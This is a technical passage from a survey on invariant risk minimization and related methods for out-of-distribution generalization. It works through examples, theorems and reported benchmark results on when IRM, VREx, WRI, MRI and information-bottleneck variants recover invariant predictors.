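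Under their assumption, an even simpler algorithm needs only a constant number of environments, but they consider it too brittle for other data. They aimed partly to explain why practitioners have succeeded with methods that match feature distributions.

The requirements for the Gaussian model and its variants compare as follows:

| Method | What it needs besides a fixed distribution of Z_c given the label | Environments for 20 spurious features |
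|---|---|---|
| IRM | Equal spurious variances, means in general position | 21 |
| IRM | Means and variances vary freely | 22 |
| ISR-Mean | Means in general position | 21 |
| ISR-Mean extended to ten classes | Class means vary independently | 3 |
| ISR-Cov | Two different spurious variances | 2 |
| Iterative Feature Matching | Randomly perturbed spurious covariances | Logarithmic in 20, constant unspecified |

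The assumption that Z_c has a fixed distribution is strong, and the running regression example violates it. The distribution of every non-zero linear combination of X1 and X2 changes with s, so a method that discards every direction whose distribution changes would also discard X1, whereas IRM keeps it.

Wang and colleagues also give a regression algorithm that needs d_e + 1 environments. It averages all the inputs in each environment, since there are no classes, and otherwise follows ISR-Mean. The causes must have the same mean in every environment, and the target must be a noiseless linear function of the causes. The spurious features are linear functions of the causes, with coefficients that change between environments.

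Under these assumptions, ordinary least squares often does better. The causal rule has zero error, so pooled least squares also reaches zero error. Any other zero-error rule must use a combination of spurious features that has the same relation to the causes in every training environment. If there are no more spurious features than causes, two environments with sufficiently different coefficients are enough to rule this out. The theorem is therefore a valid guarantee for the algorithm but gives no reason to prefer the algorithm to ERM in that setting. The pooled regression failed in the running example because of noise in Y, which the theorem excludes.

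### The size of the shift

These counts depend on whether environments are different or degenerate, not on how far apart they are. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that larger shifts between training environments bring even ERM close to the invariant predictor. Their main example is the two-variable regression with variance b for N_Y and c for N2, where least squares gives X2 a weight of b/(b + c). When c is much larger than b, this weight is close to zero.

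The formula shows that ERM benefits from noise in the spurious feature, which is different from a large shift. A single environment with b = 1 and c = 1,000 has no shift, yet ERM gives X2 a weight of about 0.001. In the running example, replacing s = 20 with s = 1,000 makes the environments differ more but increases the weight on X2, because the noise in Y grows.

Their regression simulation has the same difficulty. It compares three environments, with c = 1, 2 and 3, to thirty, with c from 1 to 30, and keeps b at 1. ERM comes closer to the true model with thirty environments. But ERM here is pooled least squares, which depends only on the average of c. That average rises from 2 to 15.5, so the weight on X2 falls from 1/3 to about 0.06. One environment with c = 15.5 would give the same weight. The simulation therefore can't separate the effect of more environments, or more varied ones, from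 that of a noisier X2.

Zheng and Teng also test images of digits whose colour correlates with the label. One training set has two environments, in which the colour disagrees with the label in 10 and 20 percent of images. A second training set uses 10 and 50 percent. The test environment reverses the correlation, with 90 percent disagreement. Moving from the first training set to the second raises test accuracy from 28.3 to 49.5 percent for ERM, and from 15.2 to 57.4 percent for IRM.

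The pooled data explain ERM's gain. Colour agrees with the label in 85 percent of images in the first training set but only 70 percent in the second, while a perfect reading of the digit's shape would be right 75 percent of the time, so colour is the better single clue only in the first set. IRM improves more than ERM, which is consistent with it benefiting from clearly different environments, but this comparison also changes the average correlation between colour and label.

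The paper's general theorems don't give a minimum number of environments for IRM. They give an upper limit on the error of any estimate, derived from Fano's lemma, which normally sets a lower limit. No useful upper limit of this kind can hold for every estimate, because an estimate that ignores the data can be wrong in all environments.

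## When linear IRM chooses the wrong predictor

In the Gaussian classification model, IRM failed because there were too few environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* describes a failure that persists with infinitely many environments. In a problem with two binary inputs, the practical version of IRM can rely on the spurious input more than ERM does.

### A shared slope is weaker than a shared mean

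In full IRM, the final regression w can be any function of the representation. Under squared error, full IRM requires a representation for which the mean of Y at each feature value is the same in every training environment. Linear IRM, the version behind IRMv1, requires only that the best linear w be the same in every training environment.

By the orthogonality condition, a predictor f passes the linear test if

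E[f(X)·(Y − f(X))] = 0 in every environment.

The full test requires the mean of Y − f(X) to be zero at every value of f(X). The linear test requires only that a weighted average of these errors be zero, so predictions that are too high at one value can offset predictions that are too low at another. Every predictor that passes the full test also passes the linear one, but some predictors pass only the linear one.

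### The two-bit problem

The target Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 is a copy of Y whose sign flips with probability α, which is the same in every environment. X2 is a copy of Y whose sign flips with probability β, which varies between environments. We want to predict Y with a linear rule aX1 + bX2.

Let p = 1 − 2α and c = 1 − 2β, which are the correlations of X1 and X2 with Y. All three variables have variance 1, and E[X1·X2] = pc. The orthogonality condition becomes

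a² + b² + 2abpc = ap + bc.

Both sides are linear in c, so a rule that satisfies the condition at two values of c satisfies it at all of them. Matching the constant terms and the coefficients of c gives

a² + b² = ap and 2abp = b.

If b = 0, then a is either 0 or p. If b is not zero, then

a = 1/(2p) and b² = 1/2 − 1/(4p²).

Léon Bottou contributed this solution to the paper, whose numbers were originally found by computer. The extra solutions exist only if p² > 1/2, that is, if α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. At α = 0.1, the rules that pass the linear test are (0, 0), (0.8, 0) and (0.625, ±0.331), however many environments we add.

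The rule 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 does not predict the mean of Y correctly in any of these three environments:

| Inputs | Prediction | Mean of Y, β = 0.2 | Mean of Y, β = 0.25 | Mean of Y, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| X1 = 1, X2 = −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

The rule predicts too high a value when the inputs agree and too low a value when they disagree. The two errors cancel in the linear test, even at β = 0.9, where X2 is usually wrong.

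Full IRM rejects this rule. Each representation amounts to a way of grouping the four possible inputs, so we can check every grouping. For any two different values of β, the only acceptable representations are a constant, X1, and the product X1·X2. The constant and the product both lead to the zero rule, so full IRM selects 0.8·X1.

Suppose the training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, and the test environment has β = 0.9. The risks below use half the squared error, as the paper does:

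| Rule | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Risk, β = 0.2 | Risk, β = 0.25 | Risk, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints 0.28 for ERM at β = 0.9, but its own coefficients give 0.30.)

Linear IRM does worse than ERM here because the predictor it chooses is the least-squares solution for an environment with β ≈ 0.17. X2 is more reliable there than in either training environment, so the predictor gives it more weight than the training data justify. Increasing the IRMv1 penalty weight λ therefore has the opposite effect from the two-variable example. The global solution's coefficient on X2 rises from 0.246 at λ = 0 towards 0.331 as λ grows.

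Linear IRM's choice among the four rules depends only on the average β in training. Below about 0.29, it selects the rule with weight 0.331 on X2, and above about 0.71, it selects the rule with weight −0.331 on X2. Between these values, it selects the correct rule, 0.8·X1. When the average is between about 0.17 and 0.29, linear IRM relies on X2 more than ERM does. Below about 0.17, it still selects the wrong rule, but ERM relies on X2 even more.

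Huh and Baidya's *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reports the same kind of failure in a regression on angles. Each input copies the target angle with some probability and is otherwise random. That probability is 0.75 for the invariant input, while for the spurious input it is 1 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other. This gives the same equations with p = 0.75, so there are extra solutions at (0.667, ±0.236). When the spurious input becomes pure noise at test time, the squared error is 1.20 for ERM, 0.50 for linear IRM and 0.44 for the invariant rule. Linear IRM therefore has less than half the error of ERM, even though it chooses the wrong rule. This comparison assumes the optimizer finds the best solution, but most of Huh and Baidya's gradient descent runs on IRMv1 did not end at the invariant one.

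*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* finds similar extra solutions with logistic loss when α is below about 0.077, so the failure is not specific to squared error.

### Why more environments do not help

The theorem for linear regression rules out every wrong predictor if the environments are in general position, so one of its assumptions must fail here. According to the paper, the theorem assumes that independent noise is added to the target, and flipping a sign doesn't do that. At α = 0.1, the error Y − 0.8·X1 is 0.2 or −1.8 when X1 = 1, and −0.2 or 1.8 when X1 = −1, so its distribution depends on X1.

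This violates the theorem's stated assumptions, but it doesn't explain the extra solutions, because the proof only requires the error to be uncorrelated with X1, and it is. The assumption relevant to the extra solutions is general position.

To see this, write out the gradient of the risk at the rule aX1 + bX2:

(a − p + pbc, b − (1 − pa)c).

General position of degree 1 requires these gradients to point in at least two directions at every rule except 0.8·X1. As c varies, the gradient moves along a straight line in the plane. If that line passes through the origin, all the gradients are parallel, and additional values of c only add points to the same line. This happens at every rule on the curve

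b² = (a − p)(a − 1/p).

The condition therefore fails for any number of environments. The two extra solutions lie on this curve. At (0.625, 0.331), for instance, every gradient points along (0.53, −1) or its opposite, and a representation can discard that direction and still keep the rule.

A Gaussian version of the problem separates the two explanations. Let

X1 = N1, where N1 has variance 1

Y = 0.8·X1 + N_Y, where N_Y has variance 0.36

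X2 = c·Y + N2, where N2 has variance 1 − c²

The noise in Y is now additive and independent of X1, as the theorem requires. But all the second moments are the same as before, so the solutions and their risks are the same too, and the extra solutions remain.

Allowing a nonlinear w doesn't help in the Gaussian version either. With jointly Gaussian variables of mean zero, the mean of Y given a linear rule is a multiple of that rule. The extra rules therefore predict the mean of Y correctly at every feature value in every environment, so they also pass the full test. Full IRM rejects them in the two-bit problem only because the mean of Y given a rule need not be a multiple of that rule when the variables are binary.

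What does help is an environment that differs in another way. If X2 takes the values 2 and −2 in a third environment, the orthogonality condition there is

a² + 4b² + 4abpc = ap + 2bc.

Together with the two earlier equations, this reduces to 3b² = 0, so the extra solutions disappear. One environment where the scale of X2 changes is more useful than any number of environments where only β changes.

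### Colored MNIST

The two-bit problem is a simplified version of Colored MNIST, the image experiment in the original IRM paper. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in red or green images, after flipping a quarter of the labels at random. The colour noise is the same as in Zheng and Teng's first training set: 10 and 20 percent in training and 90 percent at test time. The 2019 accuracies, averaged over ten runs, were:

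| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

In this experiment α = 0.25, so p = 0.5 and p² = 0.25. The extra solutions exist only when p² > 1/2, so in the two-bit version only the zero rule and 0.5·X1 pass the linear test. The failure appears when the invariant feature is a better predictor than in this benchmark.

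Information that an analyst would not have also helped IRMv1 reach 66.9 percent. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the original experiment tuned IRMv1 by choosing the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. The 2021 paper instead ran both methods 100 times with random settings and squared error. At α = 0.25, IRMv1 still had a much lower test risk than ERM. But choosing the network with the lowest training objective gave a notably higher test risk than always predicting zero.

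At α = 0.1, with colour noise of 20 and 25 percent, the advantage disappeared, and IRMv1 and ERM had similar test risks. The networks chosen on training data did about as well as the zero rule. IRMv1 did not do worse than ERM, although the exact solution would. The predicted failure was more visible in a network that processed shape and colour separately, especially when colour replaced shape as the invariant feature.

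This failure can be invisible in accuracy. Any rule with a > |b| has the same sign as X1, so ERM, full IRM and linear IRM are all 90 percent accurate in every environment in the table of risks above. Huh and Baidya observed this on images with 10 percent label noise. With an optimizer that adjusts the constraint's weight during training, IRMv1 reached 91 percent test accuracy and their own method 90 percent, but the cross-entropy test risks were 0.47 and 0.29, compared with 0.24 for a model trained on data where colour was uninformative. With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to the zero predictor.

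Later results with IRM have been mixed. In Zheng and Teng's 2026 experiments at the same noise levels, IRM did worse than ERM and fell far short of its 2019 accuracy, which suggests that the result depends heavily on training details.

Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, compared methods on five image collections from DomainBed, a benchmark suite for generalization to new data sources. ERM averaged 62.0 percent accuracy and IRM averaged 60.1 percent. Most of the gap came from DomainNet, where ERM scored 33.5 percent and IRM scored 22.7 percent. On the other four collections, the two methods were within two points of each other. All methods started from the same features of an ERM-trained network and used validation data from the test environment, so the comparison provides little evidence about training a whole network with IRM.

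### Several invariant predictors

Full IRM can also choose the wrong predictor when more than one useful predictor is invariant. An invariant predictor's risk can change between environments, so the one with the lowest training risk may not have the lowest OOD risk.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with a target Y = ±1 and two independent inputs, X1 and X2, that take the values −1, 0 and 1. X1 takes each value with probability 1/3. X2 is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ and takes each of the other values with probability 1/3 − θ, where θ varies across environments between −1/6 and 1/3. In every environment, the mean of Y is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone, but the mean given both inputs depends on θ.

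For almost any two values of θ, the only non-zero predictors that full IRM accepts use just one of the inputs. The best two have these risks, again with half the squared error:

- 0.3·X1 has risk 0.47.
- 0.3·X2 has risk 0.47 + 0.09θ.

If all the training environments have θ < 0, IRM selects 0.3·X2. As θ approaches 1/3, X2 is almost always zero, so the risk approaches 0.5, the same as for always predicting zero. The other predictor's risk would have stayed at 0.47. Adding training environments with negative θ doesn't change the choice, because IRM has already found every invariant predictor and selects the one with the lowest training risk.

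Linear IRM selects a better predictor than full IRM here. X1 and X2 are uncorrelated, so 0.3·X1 + 0.3·X2 is the least-squares solution for every θ, and both ERM with linear rules and linear IRM select it. Its risk is 0.44 + 0.09θ, which is below 0.47 in every environment. Full IRM rejects it because the mean of Y at some values of X1 + X2 changes with θ. A predictor that fails the full invariance test can therefore have lower risk than every predictor that passes it.

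In linear regression, general position of degree 1 prevents this kind of choice because it makes the causal rule the only non-zero invariant predictor. One could also require the joint distribution of Y and the features to stay the same across environments, which would keep the risk constant. In this example, that requirement would exclude 0.3·X2 and keep 0.3·X1. But it would also exclude "predict X1" in the two-variable example, where the variance of X1 changes.

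### Conditions under which IRM minimizes OOD risk

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that full IRM does minimize OOD risk under a different set of assumptions. They split the inputs into X1 and X2 and allow every environment in which Y has a given distribution conditional on X1. Both the distribution of X1 and the relation of X2 to the other variables can change in any way. Their version of IRM requires the whole distribution of Y given the features to be invariant, not only its mean. For squared error, the theorem has four conditions:

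1. The continuous representations that are invariant in training are exactly those that are invariant in all environments.
2. The training environments together cover every possible value of X1.
3. The feature space has more dimensions than X1, so a representation can keep all of X1.
4. The density of Y given X1 is continuous.

The proof first shows that predicting the mean of Y given X1 minimizes OOD risk. As with the causal regression, this is because every environment has a counterpart in which X2 is useless but the distribution of X1 and Y is the same.

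We still need to show that an invariant representation can't depend on X2. Suppose that Φ distinguishes two values of X2, u and v, at some fixed value of X1. Choose a set N that contains Y with probability strictly between 0 and 1 at this value of X1. In one environment, let X2 be u when Y is in N and v otherwise, and in another do the reverse. When Φ takes its value for u, Y is certainly in N in the first environment and certainly not in N in the second, so Φ isn't invariant. Every invariant representation is therefore a function of X1 alone, and among these the mean of Y given X1 has the lowest training risk.

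This theorem is much more general than the one for linear regression because it allows nonlinear relations and any continuous representation. But its first condition assumes the linear theorem's conclusion, that invariance in training carries over to unseen environments. Toyota and Fukumizu leave open which training environments satisfy this condition in their setting. The second condition requires training data across the whole range of X1, whereas a linear rule can extrapolate. The theorem also does not cover the two-variable example, because the variance of Y given X1 changes with s.

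*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives one condition under which invariance carries over from the training environments to the whole family. If the inputs and target take finitely many values and every probability is an analytic function of a parameter θ (one that equals its power series near each point), then almost any two training environments have the same fully invariant predictors as the whole family. For a given group of inputs, the mean of Y either is constant over the family or differs between almost any two values of θ. There are finitely many groups, so almost any two environments differ in every group mean that varies over the family.

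The corresponding result for linear IRM is weaker because it requires training environments that fill a region of positive volume in the parameter space, which no finite number of environments can do. The paper's result for full IRM also requires this when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

Continuity without analyticity isn't enough. In the paper's counterexample, β first increases from 0 to 0.3 while α stays at 0.1, and then α changes while β stays fixed. X1 looks invariant across the first-stage environments, even if there are infinitely many of them, but its relation to Y changes in the second stage.

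The example with 0.3·X1 and 0.3·X2 satisfies the analytic condition, so knowing all the invariant predictors does not guarantee the lowest OOD risk. Toyota and Fukumizu avoid this problem by allowing far more environments, including ones where the relation between X2 and Y changes, so 0.3·X2 isn't invariant across all of them. Training data in which only θ varies would then violate their first condition, because 0.3·X2 would look invariant even though it isn't.

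### Equalizing the risks

Risk extrapolation (REx) requires, in the limit, equal risks across the training environments instead of a shared regression. Its most common version, VREx, minimizes the average of these risks plus a penalty on their variance.

In the two-bit problem, the risk of a linear rule is

(1 + a² + b² − 2ap)/2 − bc(1 − ap).

The risk is the same at different values of c only if b = 0 or a = 1/p. Under this constraint, the risk is lowest at a = p and b = 0, so VREx with a large penalty finds the invariant rule from any two environments. Equal risk also rules out 0.3·X2 in the three-valued example. But in the two-variable example, where the noise in Y changes, VREx selects "predict X2".

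Wong and colleagues show that equalizing risks can fail even if the distribution of Y given the invariant features never changes. Suppose these features distinguish easy cases, where the best predictor's expected squared error is 1, from hard cases, where it is 9. If 80 percent of cases are easy in one environment and 20 percent in another, the predictor's risks are 2.6 and 7.4. VREx penalizes this difference although the predictor is correct in both environments.

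Their method, weighted risk invariance (WRI), weights each case by how common its invariant features are in the other environment. In the first environment, the weighted risk is

0.8·0.2·1 + 0.2·0.8·9 = 1.6.

In the second environment, the weighted risk is 0.2·0.8·1 + 0.8·0.2·9, which is also 1.6. The weighted risks always match for a predictor that uses only invariant features, since each case has the same expected error and the same product of frequencies in both environments. Wong and colleagues prove the converse for a linear regression model with a fixed noise level in Y, under their own general position condition. If there are more environments than spurious features, any linear rule with equal weighted risks across environments gives the spurious features zero weight.

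The weights depend on the invariant features, which are unknown at the start. WRI therefore alternates between estimating their density and fitting the predictor, without a guarantee that this converges. Wong and colleagues tested it on Colored MNIST with label noise that depends on the digit, and again after changing how common each digit is across environments:

| Method | Test accuracy, same digit frequencies | Test accuracy, different digit frequencies |
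|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| VREx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| WRI | 75.1% | 74.7% |

As in their DomainBed comparison, where WRI averaged 62.5 percent and VREx 61.0 percent, these results rely on validation data from the test environment.

Huh and Baidya's method, MRI, equalizes a different quantity, E[f(X)·Y], across environments. The linear IRM test instead requires E[f(X)·Y] = E[f(X)²] within each environment and lets both sides change from one environment to the next. For linear rules, MRI's constraint is linear, so the problem is convex and has no bad local minima. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI removes all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the vectors E[Z·Y], where Z contains the spurious features, are in general position. The method assumes that the distributions of the target and the invariant features don't change.

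All three alternatives solve the two-bit problem, but none of them recovers "predict X1" in the two-variable example, where the noise in Y and the variance of X1 both change. With two training environments and exact constraints, the selected linear rules are:

| Method | Two-bit problem, β = 0.2 and 0.25 | Two-variable example, s = 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear IRM | 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 | X1 |
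| VREx | 0.8·X1 | X2 |
| WRI, weighted by the density of X1 | 0.8·X1 | X2 |
| MRI | 0.8·X1 | 0 |

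## Why the guarantee holds for regression and not for classification

The theorem for linear regression holds whatever values the inputs take at test time. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* shows that linear classification has no such guarantee. A classifier can be invariant and make no errors in training, yet be wrong on every example in a new environment. The two cases differ because a regression target fixes the value of a linear rule at each data point, while a class label fixes only its sign.

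### Support and information

The support of a variable is the set of values it can take. In the paper's terms, a variable satisfies support overlap if every value it takes in any environment also occurs in some training environment. How often each value occurs may differ between environments.

The invariant features are fully informative if, given those features, the other inputs add no information about the target in any environment, and partially informative otherwise. In the two-variable example, X1 is partially informative because X2 contains the noise N_Y. If X2 were X1 plus unrelated noise, X1 would be fully informative.

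The paper argues that most human-labelled image datasets are fully informative, because annotators recognize a cow by its shape and ignore the grass. A blurred photograph might be an exception. Colored MNIST is partially informative because its colours depend on the final labels, after some have been randomly flipped.

Linear regression can generalize out of distribution without support overlap, whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative about the label. If they are fully informative, pooled least squares (ERM) finds the causal rule as long as no input is an exact linear function of the others. If they are partially informative, ERM fails, but IRM succeeds if the environments are in general position.

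### One dataset, two tasks

Let z1 be an invariant feature that is uniform on the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and let the label Y be the sign of z1. The spurious feature z2 is 0.5·Y in one training environment and Y in the other. The loss is 0–1 loss, the fraction of examples that a rule misclassifies.

The rule sign(z1 + z2) makes no errors in either training environment. No other classifier on the feature z1 + z2 can do better, so the rule satisfies the IRM constraint. But if z2 = −3·Y at test time, z1 + z2 always has the wrong sign, because |z1| is at most 2.

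The same holds for many other rules of the form sign(z1 + b·z2):

| b | Error in training | Error, z2 = −3·Y | Error, z2 = −30·Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Adding training environments where z2 is some other positive multiple of Y does not rule out any of these. An environment with z2 = −3·Y would rule out b = 0.5 and b = 1, but b = 0.3 would still make no errors there, even though it is always wrong when z2 = −7·Y. As long as z2 is bounded in training, some non-zero b always makes no training errors.

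Now keep the same inputs and make the target Y = z1, without noise. A linear rule a·z1 + b·z2 has zero squared error only if it is exactly right at every training point. The points (1, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) both occur in the first environment, so

a + 0.5·b = 1 and 2a + 0.5·b = 2.

Subtracting gives a = 1, and then b = 0. ERM therefore recovers z1 from a single environment, and the rule stays correct for any value of z2. The two points span the plane of inputs, so a linear function's values at those points determine it everywhere.

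Training the classifier with logistic loss does not solve the problem. When a line can separate the data, gradient descent on this loss tends towards the boundary with the largest margin, which here is sign(z1 + 0.5·z2). The IRMv1 penalty helps little, because the score 10·(z1 + z2) has a penalty below one ten-billionth in both training environments.

### The impossibility result

The general model keeps the mixing from the regression theorem, X = S(Z1, Z2), but assumes S is invertible. The label is 1 if w*·Z1 ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and then flips with probability q < 1/2. The flips are independent of all the features, so the invariant features Z1 are fully informative. The distributions of Z1 and Z2 may change in any way. The rule that uses the true boundary w* has error q in every environment, and no rule can have a smaller OOD risk.

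The theorem makes two assumptions about the training environments:

- The invariant features are bounded.
- They are strictly separable, meaning that they all lie at least some distance c > 0 from the true boundary.

So no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of q in every environment. The proof also assumes at least two invariant features.

If no training value of Z1 has length greater than B, then adding a vector of length at most c/(2B) to w* changes each score by at most c/2, so no score changes sign. Each of the infinitely many boundaries obtained this way could have produced the same training data. An algorithm returns only one classifier, so it is wrong for all but one of them. A test environment can then place all its data where the returned boundary and the true one disagree, which gives an error of 1 − q.

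For example, with c = 1 and B = 2, the boundaries (1, 0) and (1, 0.25) agree on all the training data, but their scores at the point (1, −8) are 1 and −1. If the training values of Z1 had instead filled a region around the origin, any tilt of the boundary would have changed some labels.

The proof shows that the data do not determine which boundary is true. An algorithm could still happen to return the true one, although the paper states that every deterministic algorithm "fails". Because Gaussian features are unbounded, the theorem does not apply to the Gaussian classification model, where IRM succeeds with enough environments.

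### When ERM and IRM succeed

Support overlap for the invariant features removes this ambiguity, because boundaries that agree on all the training values then agree on all the test values too. The spurious features still matter. The paper proves two results for bounded, separable invariant features with support overlap and bounded spurious features:

- If the pair (Z1, Z2) also satisfies support overlap, every solution of ERM or IRM has error q in every environment, even if it uses spurious features.
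- If the spurious features can take new values, ERM and IRM both have solutions that fail. A rule with a small enough weight on Z2 makes no extra errors in training, but a large value of Z2 can reverse its prediction.

The first result requires overlap for the pair (z1, z2), not only for each feature separately. In the example, an environment with z2 = −Y contains new combinations of z1 and z2 but no new values of either. The rule sign(z1 + 2·z2) is always right in training, but in this environment it is wrong whenever |z1| < 2.

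The second result shows that some solutions are bad rules, but it doesn't show that training must find one. Predicting from z1 alone also solves both problems, though it scores no better than the bad rules on either objective.

### Adding an information bottleneck

The paper's remedy is to choose the solution that keeps the least information about the inputs. This idea comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input X into a representation Φ(X) that still predicts Y. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) describes the principle as a trade-off between two amounts of mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero for independent variables. The mutual information between X and Φ(X) is the number of bits needed to encode X as Φ(X), and the mutual information between Φ(X) and Y measures how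 well we can recover Y from Φ(X). If the variables are discrete and Φ is a fixed function of X, the first amount equals the entropy of Φ(X).

For example, let X1 be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let Y = X1, and let X2 agree with X1 in 90 percent of cases. Keeping both inputs takes 1.47 bits, while keeping either one takes 1 bit. Only X1 achieves zero error with 1 bit, so the bottleneck selects it.

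The combined method, IB-IRM, solves this problem:

minimize the summed entropy of w∘Φ over the training environments,

subject to an average training risk of at most r and the IRM constraint.

Dropping the IRM constraint gives IB-ERM. Entropy is hard to optimize for continuous variables, so the method penalizes the variance of the output instead. Among continuous variables with a given variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, so a small variance keeps the entropy low. The practical objective adds κ·Var(Φ) to the IRMv1 objective, where κ sets the strength of the variance penalty.

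The bottleneck alone can select a spurious feature when the invariant features are only partially informative. Suppose Y depends on whether two random bits are equal and is then flipped with probability 0.25, while a spurious bit disagrees with Y in 10 or 20 percent of cases. The spurious bit has lower entropy than the two invariant bits and predicts Y better, so only the invariance constraint excludes it.

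The paper's results for the four methods are as follows, where "yes" means that the method has a guarantee under some further conditions:

| Task | Information in invariant features | Support overlap | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Full | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Partial | Not needed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Classification | Full or partial | None | No | No | No | No |
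| Classification | Full | Invariant features only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partial | Invariant features only | No | No | No | Yes |
| Classification | Full | All features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partial | All features | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The guarantee in the fifth row covers only binary features, with invariant features whose distribution never changes.

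### What the bottleneck guarantee assumes

For fully informative features, the theorem keeps the classification model with bounded, separable invariant features and support overlap for Z1. It sets r = q and adds an assumption about how the spurious features arise in training:

Z2 = A·Z1 + W,

where A is a fixed matrix and W is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of Z1. Every solution of IB-ERM and IB-IRM then has error q in all environments.

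To prove this, take a rule with score u·Z1 + v·Z2 and substitute for Z2:

u·Z1 + v·Z2 = (u + Aᵀv)·Z1 + v·W.

If the rule achieves error q in training, the score has the correct sign for every value of W. Since v·W has mean zero, it cannot always move the score towards the correct sign, so the score still has the correct sign without v·W. Adding independent noise to a bounded discrete variable raises its entropy, so dropping v·W lowers the score's entropy. A solution must therefore have v = 0.

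This argument works for discrete features, where rescaling the score does not change its entropy. For continuous features, shrinking the score lowers its entropy, so the paper sets a minimum length for the coefficients. This leaves a gap in the proof, because the coefficients of the rule without v·W may be shorter than that minimum.

For example, let Z1 have the same distribution as z1 above, and let Z2 = Z1 + W, with W uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The rule 0.8·Z1 − 0.6·Z2 has a coefficient vector of length 1 and makes no errors in training. Its score equals 0.2·Z1 − 0.6·W, which has an entropy of about −0.62 (entropy can be negative for continuous variables). The rule Z1 also has length 1, but its entropy is 0.69. Minimizing entropy subject to a minimum length of 1 therefore favours a rule that uses the spurious feature.

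### Experiments

The variance penalty was tested on the linear problems of Aubin and colleagues. In the fully informative classification problem with three environments, ERM misclassified 42 percent of test examples and IRM 45 percent, while IB-ERM and IB-IRM made almost no errors. With six environments, IB-ERM's error was 2 percent, but IB-IRM's rose to 43 percent. In the regression problem with three environments, the squared error was 13.4 for ERM, 13.0 for IB-ERM, 11.2 for IRM and 11.7 for IB-IRM.

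The paper also reports test accuracy on four image tasks:

| Images | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, colour depends on the digit | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Original Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Animals photographed by camera traps | 49.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 25.1% |

In the first task, the digit fully determines the label, and the bottleneck adds more than ten points. A model trained on images with uninformative colours reached 99.0 percent, so most of the gap remains. The Colored MNIST results used validation data from the test environment. With tuning on training environments instead, all four methods scored between 16 and 20 percent.

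The penalty can also speed up training. For a binary example like the one above, the paper proves that gradient descent on the exponential loss eventually removes the spurious weight with or without the penalty. In one setting, after the same training time, the ratio of spurious to invariant weight was 0.001 with the penalty and at least 0.09 with ERM. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) also reports experiments that support using the bottleneck to learn invariant features.

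### When the spurious feature is simpler

The example with z1 and z2 violates the theorem's assumption about Z2 because z2 depends on the label, so it isn't a linear function of z1 plus independent noise. In each training environment z2 takes only two values, while z1 takes a continuous range, so an entropy penalty on the representation favours z2. The resulting rule is wrong on every example when z2 = −3·Y.

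Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a discrete version. The invariant feature takes six values with equal probability, for an entropy of 2.6 bits, and the spurious feature takes two, for an entropy of 1 bit. Both predict the label perfectly in training, so IB-IRM selects the lower-entropy spurious feature, and its test error is 100 percent once the sign reverses. Deng and Jia prove that all four methods fail whenever a linear boundary on the spurious features separates the labels across all training environments and these features have lower entropy than the invariant ones. Such a boundary is likely when there are many spurious features and few environments.

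They also show that support overlap is stricter than necessary. It is enough for every linear boundary on Z1 that is optimal in training to remain optimal at test time. For example, if all the boundaries pass through the origin, doubling every invariant feature produces new values but changes no label or prediction.

Their own method asks for extra labels:

1. Fit a classifier with IB-ERM.
2. Split the input into the directions the classifier uses and those it ignores.
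3. Take one example and make two altered copies, with the directions in use set to large negative values in one and large positive values in the other.
4. Ask a person to label both copies. If the labels differ, keep the classifier. If they are the same, discard those directions and start again.

In the z1 and z2 example, the first round would select z2. Changing z2 would not change the true label, so the method would discard it and find z1 in the next round. Deng and Jia prove that the method works even with a single training environment, under their weaker condition and three models of how spurious features arise. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the method relies on that condition and on labels for inputs outside the training data.

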